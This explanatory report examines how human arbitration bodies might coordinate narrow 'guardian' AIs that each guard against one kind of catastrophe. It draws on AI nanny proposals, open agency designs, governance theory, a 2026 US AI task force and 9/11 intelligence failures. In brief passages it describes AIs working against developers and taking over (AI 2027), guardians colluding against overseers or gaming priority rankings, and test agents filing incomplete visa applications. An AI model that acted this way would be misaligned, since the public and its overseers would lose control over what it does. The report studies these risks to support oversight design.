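# Human arbitration bodies as coordinators of narrow guardian AIs

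## Narrow guardian AIs and the threats that fall between them

A guardian AI is a highly capable AI system whose job is to prevent one class of catastrophe. One guardian might watch for epidemics, another for attacks on computer networks, and another for failures of the power grid. Each would have a mandate that sets written limits on what it may watch, decide and do. When a danger crosses those limits, two guardians may have incompatible plans, or none may have the authority to act. One proposed solution is an arbitration body, a council or tribunal of people that decides such cases and can bind the guardians to its decisions.

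Guardians of this sort are hypothetical. Nobody has publicly given an AI system standing authority over a whole class of catastrophe, and there appears to be no published, detailed design for a tribunal that would rule between several of them. Anyone studying the idea has to draw on older proposals for protective AI, research on groups of software agents, and human institutions that settle similar disputes. Today's AI systems offer only partial evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, states that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. This is evidence of what a network guardian might be able to detect, but little evidence of how such a system would behave with the power to cut off a country's hospitals, or how people would treat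 its advice in an emergency.

### From one nanny to several guardians

The idea of narrow guardian AIs grew out of an earlier proposal for a single system. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) suggested building a machine somewhat more intelligent than people that would protect humanity from its own technology for a while and then step aside. He wanted to give humanity more time before the Singularity, the point at which machines far more intelligent than people would cause changes that nobody can predict.

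His argument has five premises. Nobody can, in practice, halt the advance of technology. As it advances, individuals and small groups need less intelligence and fewer resources to do great damage. People also become less able to monitor what others are building and to prevent the worst of it. A protective AI is much easier to build than a vastly superhuman one that reliably turns out well. The fifth premise is a value judgement that a permanent or very long block on new technology would be undesirable.

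The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance, control of a huge number of robots, and a fixed set of goals. Goertzel's design would strongly inhibit it from changing those goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that delays the Singularity forever.

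Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect way to specify the nanny's goals precisely enough. He proposed a further goal, that the nanny stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions, but conceded that it might misread that one too. An objector asked what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw shortly after the nanny was running, when it was too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel replied, "Oops." The problem is serious because a single protector with worldwide reach leaves nobody in a position to correct it.

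Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised a technical objection, reported in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019). They held that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. If they are right, the nanny is no easier to build than the AI it was supposed to postpone, and Goertzel's argument loses its fourth premise.

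In response to the criticism, Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* drops the superhuman general intelligence. Narrow AI does well within a limited range of tasks. His system would get its power from large amounts of data and other resources, without general problem-solving ability. Under his plan, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first combine several narrow systems, for instance for codebreaking, war planning and weapons engineering, to gain a decisive advantage over every rival. It would then run a global surveillance system, an "AI police", to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. Turchin calls the plan "dangerous but realistic".

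Narrow tools do not by themselves spread power. In Turchin's scheme, many limited systems serve one owner with one aim, and that owner is a state that has just overpowered all the others. Turchin and colleagues also list a net of narrow AIs as one of four possible levels for building an AI nanny, with Goertzel's version as the most intelligent.

A speculative forum post, *Preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, comes closer to dividing the power itself. It describes several separately trained AI guardians that monitor one another, so that a catastrophe would require more than half of them to go wrong together and hide it from the rest. These guardians do not specialise in different dangers, though, and the post concedes that people would at some point have to settle their disputes. Goertzel's later *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* also leans away from a lone protector,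 arguing for an open, decentralised network whose reasoning outsiders can inspect and contest.

Guardians with separate mandates would split the protective work by type of catastrophe.

### What division buys and what it costs

The simplest reason to divide the work is that a system with few powers can do only limited harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that narrowing the scope of commercial software agents that answer customers or process claims makes them less general, but also more controllable and less able to cause damage. Security engineers call this least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. It is the first of the ten principles for managing agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A disease guardian built this way could read laboratory reports and raise alarms, but it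 could not switch off a substation, even if its goals turned out to be wrong or somebody stole control of it.

Narrow guardians are also easier to test. Programmers already split large programs into parts with few inputs and outputs, partly because, as *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* points out, such parts are easier to test and debug. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar idea to advanced AI in general, which he pictured as a collection of task-focused services. Testers could give a disease guardian the records of past outbreaks and grade its answers. It is hard to see what the equivalent test would be for a system responsible for everything.

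*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that a group of agents is easiest to justify when its members really differ in their permissions, models, sensors, institutional owners or checkable expertise. In catastrophe prevention, separate guardians for epidemics and power grids mostly meet this test, because their data come from different instruments, different agencies own them, and different experts can judge the results. Their models may not differ, though. If every guardian runs on the same company's model, they may share its blind spots, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents with the same blind spots can amplify each other's errors when they debate.

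When protection is divided among narrow guardians, checking each one separately does not show whether the whole arrangement is safe. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes groups in which a single agent looks reasonable in isolation but the interaction produces something unsafe. Responsibility is then hard to assign because the decision grew out of many exchanges. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* credits separate roles with making the boundaries of responsibility explicit, but also warns that they can spread one model's error through several roles and obscure which component made a consequential choice. Mandates make responsibility clear in ordinary cases, but it becomes much less clear once a decision has passed through several systems.

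Several agents also don't necessarily reason better than one. The same survey cites a 2026 preprint in which single agents matched or beat several multi-agent arrangements on multi-step reasoning when both had the same computation budget for reasoning. The result covers only the models and tasks tested, but it suggests that the case for separate guardians should rest on containment and testing, not on an assumption that a group of AIs is more intelligent. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) warns that concentrating intelligence in one agent can make safety problems worse, while using several specialised agents adds coordination failures.

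Dividing power among guardians may also limit it less than it appears to. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that AI agents can communicate at very high bandwidth, may be copies of one underlying model, and may together reach goals that none could reach alone. These traits are useful to a company that wants work done, but they are a reason to restrict what the guardians can arrange among themselves if the guardians were separated to keep any one system from holding too much power. Restricting their contact makes them more likely to miss a danger that falls between them, so no level of restriction removes both problems.

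Most of this evidence concerns software agents that write code, search for documents or answer questions. How far it applies to guardian AIs is uncertain, and the stakes there would be much higher.

### Gaps, chains and conflicts

A cross-mandate threat is a danger that no single guardian's mandate covers, or one for which two guardians' remedies conflict. It can take three forms, each requiring a different response from the people who handle it. The examples here are invented.

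A gap exists when no guardian's mandate covers a danger. Suppose there are guardians for human disease, computer networks and the power grid, and a new fungus begins to kill wheat across a continent. The disease guardian may well be the first to recognise the fungus from genetic data, but its mandate is limited to human disease, so it has no authority to close a border to grain or order a field burned. The other two guardians' mandates don't cover wheat either. Since no guardian has permission to act, someone has to grant it or take on the job.

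A chain is harder to notice because each guardian monitors only one stage, which looks harmless alone. The network guardian logs the theft of a maintenance calendar from a water company, which it classes as a petty offence. The grid guardian receives a properly completed request to take a substation out of service for one night. The disease guardian detects that a delivery of chlorine to a town will arrive a week late. Each of these events is common, but together they suggest that someone is about to leave the town without safe water. Each guardian has the authority to act on its own stage but no reason to do so, so preventing the harm depends on someone combining information from all three systems.

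Guardians conflict when one's remedy damages another's work. For example, an intrusion may be spreading through the networks that link a region's hospitals while the disease guardian is tracking an outbreak through laboratory reports that the hospitals send over those networks. The network guardian's remedy is to disconnect the hospitals before the intruder reaches more of them. That would stop the reports, and the disease guardian would lose track of where the disease is spreading. If the hospitals stay connected, the intruder may get into the laboratories as well, and the reports may stop anyway or be falsified. Neither guardian has malfunctioned, and their mandates contain no rule for which of them prevails.

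Writing such a rule in advance would help with easy cases. A rule that always puts containing an intrusion first works well in a week without an outbreak, but badly when the disease is spreading quickly and the intruder is moving slowly. The right answer depends on how quickly each threat is spreading, how many days of reports the disease guardian can do without, and whether the hospitals can telephone their results instead. It also depends on how to weigh the needs of patients already in the wards, whose treatment requires working computers, against those of people outside who have not yet caught the disease and need someone to track it. No measurement can settle that judgement, and passing every test of containing intrusions doesn't show that a network guardian can make it well.

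Another AI would need to monitor every domain and overrule every guardian to make the comparison. That comes close to rebuilding Goertzel's nanny on top of the systems meant to replace it. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* notes that a supervisory agent can make a group more robust but shifts trust to the supervisor. The guardians might instead negotiate an answer, though *AI Agent Systems* lists reliably resolving disagreements between agents as an open problem. Giving the decision to a human body also shifts trust, to its members and their sources of information.

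### In the loop and on the loop

The arbitration body's founders must decide whether the guardians need a person's approval before they act. They can put a human in the loop, which means the guardians act only after a person approves, or on the loop, which means the guardians act without waiting for approval and a person can intervene.

In the hospital case, a network guardian with a human in the loop would request permission to disconnect the hospitals, which would stay online until someone approved. The disease guardian would keep receiving their reports, but the intruder would keep moving through the network. With a human on the loop, the guardian would disconnect the hospitals at once, and a person watching could order them reconnected. The intruder would not get that extra time, but the wards might lose access to their records before anyone read the alert.

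A slow human in the loop therefore prolongs the original danger, while a slow human on the loop prolongs any mistaken remedy. Being on the loop also works only if people can actually stop the system, and it is of little use when the action is irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, and a guardian could satisfy one without the other. For example, it could have a stop button but nobody monitoring it, or an official monitoring it who has no way to stop it.

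The arrangement can vary by action. A network guardian might block one suspicious computer on its own while a person watches, but need approval before disconnecting a hospital.

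## Proposals to keep coordination in human hands

Several writers have described arrangements in which AI systems do most of the work and people make the important choices. None of them had a group of guardians with separate mandates in mind, so each design covers only part of what an arbitration body would have to do. The designs differ mostly in whether people decide before any AI acts, after the AIs have drawn up plans, or case by case as problems arise.

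### Choosing among plans that AIs propose

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* also explained how people might use advice from systems more capable than themselves. Some AIs would compete to propose solutions, while others would compete to find flaws in them and keep no memory between rounds. Drexler argued that systems with different knowledge and roles would find it hard to keep up a joint deception under those conditions.

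In 2023 Drexler developed this into the open agency model. He contrasted it with the older picture of a unitary agent, a single AI that has its own goals, plans in private and carries out its own plans. An open agency separates those jobs. People supply a goal as a prompt, and generative models produce many different plans, most of which go unused. Other systems compare and criticise the plans. Task-focused agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions.

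Drexler's recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is more explicit about who chooses. People choose among plans, and AI advisers help them by identifying problems and clarifying trade-offs. He models this on an ordinary large organisation, in which planners draw up alternatives, managers pick one and separate units carry it out. Such organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody in them understood the whole project.

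In the hospital case, for example, an intruder is spreading through the same networks that carry outbreak reports. One AI might propose cutting every connection, and another might propose keeping a single line open for the laboratories. A critic might then point out that the intruder has already reached the laboratory server in two of the hospitals. The arbitrators would know about that weakness when they chose between the plans, without having to find it themselves.

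Drexler thinks the open agency model works best for projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long period. He accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic for driving a car, where decisions come quickly. Blocking an intruder is more like driving, so the model seems better suited to disputes between guardians than to their routine work.

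Drexler's answer to the worry that AIs will seek power relies on bounded tasks, because a system that has to finish on time and within budget gains little from grabbing resources. Preventing epidemics, by contrast, has no end date. The guardians' founders could break it into bounded tasks, such as reviewing this week's laboratory reports, but someone would have to keep issuing them.

Drexler says almost nothing about how the humans in his model would coordinate. He writes that the world doesn't need a world-dominating AI to make catastrophically dangerous goals unachievable, but that doing so may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve. He doesn't say who makes the choices, how they settle disagreements, or what happens when two agencies adopt conflicting plans. An arbitration body would be one way to fill that gap.

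### Settling the specification first

David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) moves the main human decision to the beginning. People, with help from AI, first build a formal model of the relevant parts of the world, mostly by consolidating existing science. They also write a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A powerful AI then does the engineering and searches for a plan that meets the specification. Software uses model-checking to verify the plan mathematically against the model and the specification before anyone carries it out.

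Dalrymple hypothesizes that the specification wouldn't need to capture everything people value, because a set of conditions people can understand would be enough to make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. The whole architecture depends on such a set existing, which is an open question.

For a group of guardians, the specification would have to state how to trade off one domain against another. It might say how many days of outbreak reports a region may lose in order to keep an intruder out of its hospitals. People could debate that figure in public when there is no emergency, and software could check whether a guardian's plan respects it. But the people who write the specification have to foresee the problem. A specification for human disease, computer networks and the power grid could easily omit a fungus that kills wheat. The architecture offers little guidance on who decides disputes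 that nobody foresaw, and a standing body would be most useful in those cases.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection to Drexler's approach that also bears on Dalrymple's. He expects that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and be unable to do the job, or one of them will become generally intelligent enough to bring back the whole alignment problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want. Dalrymple replied that in his architecture the powerful system is in the planning step, where the formal specification and the checks direct it. He conceded that this avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He called it a compromise motivated by short timelines and slow theoretical progress.

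Soares's dilemma applies to guardians too. To anticipate sabotage, a grid guardian probably has to understand software, engineering and the people who might attack. A guardian that understands all this is narrow only in what it is permitted to do. A human arbitration body can't solve this problem by issuing rulings, because rulings work only if the guardians obey them.

### Reviewing cases as they arise

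Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains a vignette in which people rule on a constant stream of cases. Bostrom asks what would protect civilisation if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. In one answer, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. When the software detects suspicious activity, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can question the wearer, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Bostrom presents this to show what preventing such a catastrophe might take, and is aware that it sounds Orwellian.

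The AI selects the recordings that deserve attention, and the officer decides what to do about them. This is close to a guardian raising an alarm for a person to judge. But each officer handles one suspect at a time, and the vignette has no procedure for cases where preventing one catastrophe makes another more likely. It also gives little detail about who decides what counts as suspicious, though whoever does so may hold the most power in the arrangement.

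In *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, a leak reveals that a leading company's newest AI may be working against its developers. Government officials then join the company's leaders on a small Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using the AIs that do most of the research. The story has two endings. In one, the Committee presses ahead and the AIs eventually take over. In the other, it slows down and the developers build systems they can control, which leaves a handful of people with authority over superintelligent AI.

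This scenario is useful here because its Committee most resembles the council that an arbitration body would need, and because even its better ending depends on the Committee members' restraint. In the story, people outside the Committee have no dependable way to appeal its decisions or replace it. A scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way.

### Three alternatives to a human body

People could also leave disputes between guardians to a generally capable coordinating AI, a fixed order of priority, or bargaining among the guardians. Each has some advantages over a council.

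A coordinating AI could read every guardian's data at once, and it might connect the stolen maintenance calendar, the substation request and the late chlorine delivery long before a committee had met. But if the guardians must follow its orders, it has roughly the same role as Goertzel's nanny. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) tests a related idea, a superintelligent AI with limited but binding authority, against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct it or shut it down), non-domination, subsidiarity (keeping decisions at the lowest level that can handle them) and resilience. Rost finds structural failures on four of the six.

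Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures, by keeping the AI within its assigned scope and making the arrangement resilient under stress. The other two seem to need new political theory. One is that citizens can't follow the AI's reasons, so it can't justify its decisions to them. The other is that a permanent gap in ability leaves people under a power they can't effectively challenge. These results concern an AI far more capable than any human. A central bank may be a closer comparison for a system only somewhat more capable than its overseers, since legislatures can assess the bank's performance and take its powers back. The objection is also weaker for a coordinating AI that only gives advice, which a human body might well want.

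A fixed order of priority is the simplest alternative. It works instantly, operators can plan around it, and guardians can't change it by arguing. But as the hospital case showed, a strict ranking ignores how serious each danger is. Designers can add thresholds and exceptions, but that means making the arbitrators' decisions in advance, much as Dalrymple's specification would. A guardian might also learn to describe its problem in whatever terms rank it highest.

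Bargaining could produce solutions that are not in any ranking. The table gives invented scores for the hospital case, on the generous assumption that both guardians' losses can be measured on one scale.

| Option | Network guardian | Disease guardian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect every hospital | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave every hospital connected | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Disconnect all but a laboratory line | 6 | 7 | 13 |

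The laboratory line has the highest total, but the guardians may never agree on it. If the network guardian may disconnect the hospitals when talks fail, it gets 10 without a deal and has no reason to accept 6. If the hospitals stay connected when talks fail, the disease guardian gets 10 and has no reason to accept 7. The result therefore depends on what happens without a deal, not on which danger is worse. A human arbitration body could order the compromise.

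The guardians could get round this by trading favours across cases, with one giving way today in return for priority next month. That might raise the total over time, but a town's protection would then depend on a bargain about some other town, and the residents would have no part in it. Bargaining is also hard to reconcile with Drexler's answer to collusion, which relies partly on adversarial roles and constrained communication. Guardians need to communicate freely to bargain well, and practice at bargaining would make them better at coordinating against their overseers.

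These options can be combined, and the disagreement is about who makes the final decision. A fixed order might cover the common cases, bargaining might yield possible compromises, and a coordinating AI might spot connections, with people deciding any remaining disputes.

### The case for human arbitrators

The argument for giving people the last word has four premises:

1. Trade-offs between domains are partly questions of value.
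2. Superior knowledge does not confer a right to rule.
3. People should be able to contest the decisions of those who hold power over them.
4. If a human body coordinates the guardians, no single AI needs authority over everything.

The hospital case depends partly on a value judgment about how to weigh patients in the wards against people who have not yet fallen ill. Other disputes would raise further questions of value, such as how much risk to impose on people who have had no say. Forecasts can't settle these questions or determine how to weigh a small chance of a very large disaster against the near certainty of a smaller one.

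The most serious objection is that AI may be better than a council at identifying what people value. *Reframing Superintelligence* suggested that systems could learn from text and video to predict what people approve of, and language models already do this to some extent. A model trained on the recorded judgements of millions of people might represent the public better than nine officials with similar educations. The natural reply is that predicting approval isn't the same as getting it, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election. This seems right, but it relies on a view about authority, since the fact that a question involves values doesn't by itself show that people must answer it.

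**Knowledge and the right to rule.** That view draws on what the political philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, which Rost applies to AI. The fallacy is to infer that someone is entitled to give orders because they know more. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat without having the right to impose that diet. On this view, a guardian AI could be right about every outbreak for a decade and still need authorisation to close a city. Daniel Viehoff also rejects the inference from expertise to authority, and his argument doesn't depend on doubting that the experts know more.

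Joseph Raz's account of authority could be used to answer Estlund's argument. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its track record. If obeying the guardians reliably prevented disasters that everyone wanted to prevent, their authority might be legitimate by Raz's test. Jason Brennan goes further and argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting political participation, which could count against a council of ordinary citizens.

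Raz's test is hard to apply to cross-mandate threats, though. Rost points out that the test requires that people can assess the authority's performance independently. Serious conflicts between guardians would probably be rare and unlike one another, and if a guardian acts and nothing terrible happens, people may never learn whether the danger was real. A disease guardian could build a convincing record on ordinary outbreaks, but that record would be little help in judging whether it should overrule the network guardian.

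Estlund's argument also applies to human arbitrators. Expertise gives an epidemiologist on the council no more right to rule than it gives a machine, and being human isn't sufficient either. The members would need to be authorised, for example by a statute, an election or a treaty. The argument therefore doesn't support a self-appointed committee of specialists, only a properly authorised body.

**Contesting power.** Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere with you arbitrarily, even if they never do. A servant with a kind master is still unfree on this account, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A guardian that can cut off a region's hospitals has similar power over the people living there, however well it behaves. Pettit thinks state coercion avoids domination only when citizens share equally in controlling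 those in power. A tribunal that hears complaints and can reverse a guardian's decisions would provide some of that control.

A tribunal would keep coordination in human hands only if its members could tell when a complaint was justified. Rost argues that the usual checks on power are less independent than they look. When the gap in ability is moderate, the other checks still work if one fails, but a radical gap weakens them all together. This is because accountability, correction and contestation all depend on people being able to understand what the powerful party is doing. A tribunal that can't follow the guardians' evidence may give everyone a fair hearing without having any control over the guardians.

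This is probably the most important objection to human arbitration, and its force depends on how capable the guardians are. If human epidemiologists can check a disease guardian's reasoning in a few days, the tribunal can use their findings to reach a decision, but adding a tribunal changes little if no group of experts could check that reasoning in a year. Narrow mandates help somewhat, since the arbitrators can call on different experts for each domain, but comparing across domains may still be too hard for anyone.

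A human body can coordinate the guardians without any AI holding authority over them all. A defect in one guardian then doesn't automatically become a defect in the whole system, and the arbitrators can order the others to work around it. This is perhaps the most practical of the four premises, because even people who care little about political philosophy have reason to accept it.

A small council may itself become a dangerous concentration of power. An order that binds every guardian affects disease control, computer networks and electricity at once. On a council of nine, five members could issue such an order, and anyone who bribed, threatened or replaced those five would control every guardian. Human rulers have abused emergency powers many times, whereas the misaligned AI that the council is supposed to guard against is still partly conjectural, so it isn't obvious that five people are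 safer than one well-tested machine.

The founders could limit the damage by restricting the body to disputes that others refer to it, giving its orders an expiry date and letting a court or legislature remove its members. Several regional bodies would spread power further. Researchers who study polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority overlap, emphasise its redundancy and room for experiment. However, overlapping bodies may contradict each other about a threat that crosses borders, and the guardians would then need somebody to settle the disagreement.

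Human control also might not last. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi describes a dispute over whether people should hand the future over to AI once they have an aligned superintelligence. thezvi opposes a handover, but expects very strong forces to push towards one and says that all the known alternatives look even worse in one way or another. This suggests that a body designed for narrow guardians may come under heavy pressure to give up its role as AI systems become more capable, though it doesn't refute any of the four premises.

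### The US Super Intelligence Force

The United States now has a human-run body that coordinates AI policy across several domains. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence, so the Force's name doesn't limit it to systems more intelligent than people.

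Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force set up three committees, as CNA reported:

- Reporting and response, under Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead.
- Critical infrastructure, under Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.
- Law enforcement and responsibility, under Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

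Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also lead a working group on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force will ask the President's science advisers to study AI's dangers in three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and the control of AI models. Two of these areas overlap with the domains that guardians might protect.

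The Force's role is advisory. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that it has 120 days to send recommendations to the President. Counting from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, that period ends in mid-February 2027. Attendees at the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and Clayton told CNBC that enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department.

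Its members, however, have powers of their own. Ferguson runs one of the agencies that would handle enforcement. An early case suggests that officials can also pressure companies without formal power to command them. During testing, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. MeriTalk cites the incident as one reason the Force is considering mandatory reporting.

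The committees' aims can conflict, much as guardians' remedies can. Officials who want companies to report attacks quickly have a reason to promise leniency, while enforcement officials may want to use the same reports as evidence. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a 12 November meeting where members discussed how infrastructure providers could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force can recommend a balance between the two aims but can't impose one by law.

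A separate Justice Department task force does something closer to arbitration within the department. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists "deconflicting" investigations and cases among its duties, which means keeping the department's offices from interfering with each other's work. If the task force asks, those offices should notify it before seeking charges in matters involving AI. It is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

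On 3 December the Force's members met six signatories of the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. These commitments concern the companies' own conduct. The Force does not direct any guardian AIs and has no procedure for ordering one AI system to give way to another.

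## How a case is referred, argued and decided

Before an arbitration body can rule, somebody has to notice a problem and bring it to the members, and the guardians have to argue for their remedies. The members then have to turn their separate opinions into one order. No published design covers these steps for guardian AIs, but economists have studied parts of the problem, and governments run bodies that settle disputes between agencies or courts. The hospital case, in which stopping an intruder would cut off the disease guardian's outbreak reports, is a useful test of each step.

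### What starts a case

A guardian or a person can refer a case to the arbitration body. The easiest trigger to define is a conflict between guardians. The rules could require each guardian to announce any major action before taking it, and an objection from another guardian would automatically open a case. For example, the network guardian might announce that it will disconnect eleven hospitals at noon, and state how long the disconnection will last and whether anyone can reverse it. The disease guardian would object that it is about to lose the laboratory reports from all eleven.

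This works only if a guardian detects that another guardian's plan affects it. The disease guardian may have no information showing that its reports pass through a server on the network guardian's list. Hospital staff probably know this, which is one reason to let people refer cases too.

Human requests matter even more when there is a gap, as with the wheat fungus, because no guardian will propose a remedy for another to oppose. A plant scientist or a farm ministry would have to ask the body to act. The founders would need to decide who may ask. Allowing anyone to do so may bring thousands of requests a day, but if only ministers can ask, the arbitrators may hear about the fungus too late. A clerk could screen requests, but would then have considerable control over what the body decides, so someone should regularly check a sample of the rejections.

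The remaining trigger, a shared alarm threshold, opens a case when the guardians' combined evidence makes a threat likely enough, even if no guardian has proposed an action. Its purpose is to catch chains, whose stages look harmless when viewed separately.

### Why separate thresholds miss chains

In the invented attack on a town's water supply, each guardian sees one signal: a stolen maintenance calendar, a request to switch off a substation or a late chlorine delivery. Suppose the chance that someone is attacking a given town in a given week is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that each signal is 20 times as likely during an attack as in an ordinary week. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

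odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 999. One signal raises them to 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%. If each guardian has one signal and refers a case only when its own estimate reaches 10%, none of the three refers this one, which is reasonable given the evidence each has. Anyone who had all three signals would multiply the starting odds by 20 three times and get 8,000 to 999, or about 89%.

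Lowering each guardian's threshold to 2% would catch the attack, but it would also produce a great many false alarms. Suppose each signal appears in 80% of attacks and 4% of ordinary weeks, which gives the same ratio of 20. Of a million cases, each covering one town for one week, about 1,000 will be attacks.

| Signals needed for a referral | Attacks referred, of 1,000 | Ordinary cases referred, of 999,000 |
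|---|---|---|
| Any one | 992 | about 115,000 |
| Any two | 896 | about 4,700 |
| All three | 512 | 64 |

If a single signal were enough to alert the arbitrators, they would get more than 100 false alarms for every real attack. If they waited for all three, they would miss almost half the attacks. Requiring two looks like a reasonable compromise, with about five false alarms per attack, but a guardian that sees only its own signal can't apply that rule, so somebody has to combine the signals.

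These figures assume that the signals are independent, both when there is an attack and when there isn't, which may not be true. A flood could delay the chlorine and also give engineers a good reason to switch off the substation. If the late delivery only doubles the odds of an attack, given the substation request, the pooled probability falls from 89% to about 44%. If all three guardians are reacting to a single forged message, they have only one piece of evidence and the probability stays near 2%. Guardians that run on the same underlying model might also make the same mistake, which would look like agreement.

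Dependence between signals can also make the evidence stronger. If engineers normally avoid switching off a substation while a town is short of chlorine, the two events will coincide less often in ordinary weeks than if they were independent, so seeing them together is more alarming. Whoever combines the signals therefore needs to consider what could have caused them rather than just multiply the ratios. An attacker who knew the threshold might also plant signals to keep the arbitrators busy with a false case.

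### Unshared intelligence before 9/11

American intelligence agencies had a similar problem before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that the attacks had fallen between the agencies' foreign and domestic mandates. The foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks overseas, while the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of terrorists already living in the United States. Nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it.

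Several agencies had evidence about two of the future 9/11 hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March it received a cable reporting that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It neither put the men on a watchlist nor told the FBI. In June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew about these connections met FBI agents investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*. The agents asked about photographs of a meeting that Mihdhar had attended in Malaysia. The CIA analyst volunteered nothing, and later said he wasn't authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst in the room also held back reports because they carried restrictions on sharing with criminal investigators. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

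Other offices had other relevant information. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August FBI agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The director of the CIA heard about Moussaoui that month but regarded him as the FBI's case. The 9/11 Commission found that the FBI's acting director didn't hear about him until the day of the attacks.

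The Commission listed ten missed opportunities between January 2000 and August 2001. It also observed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, could have identified Hazmi from its own database. The NSA didn't do so because it saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and nobody made one. A guardian that answers every question honestly could fail in the same way if nobody asks it the relevant question.

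Sharing the information wasn't enough either. By late August, FBI analysts had worked out that Mihdhar was in the country and asked the New York office to find him. They marked the request as routine, which allowed 30 days, and the job went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. *How to Do It?* (2004), the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, concludes that nobody was firmly in charge of the case. For the same reason, when guardians share an alarm, a named person should be responsible for following it up.

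Pooling might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission doubted that watchlisting the two men would have been enough by itself, because al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. It also thought that acting on the Phoenix memo wouldn't have uncovered the plot. Officials in 2001 also had to pick out the few reports that mattered from a great many others, without hindsight.

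### Who should pool the evidence

The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine intelligence from every agency, plan joint operations and track their progress. The agencies would still carry out the operations. If an agency head objected to a task and nobody could easily resolve the disagreement, it could go to the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, and to the President. The Commission thought the centre's most serious disadvantage was that it might concentrate too much power in one place.

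Guardians could have a similar pooling office, staffed by people using software that reads reports from every domain. The office could open a case but not give orders, which would limit the damage if its software were faulty or its staff corrupt. It would still have considerable influence over the arbitrators, because it would choose what they see. Letting the guardians pool evidence among themselves would be faster, but it would make collusion easier.

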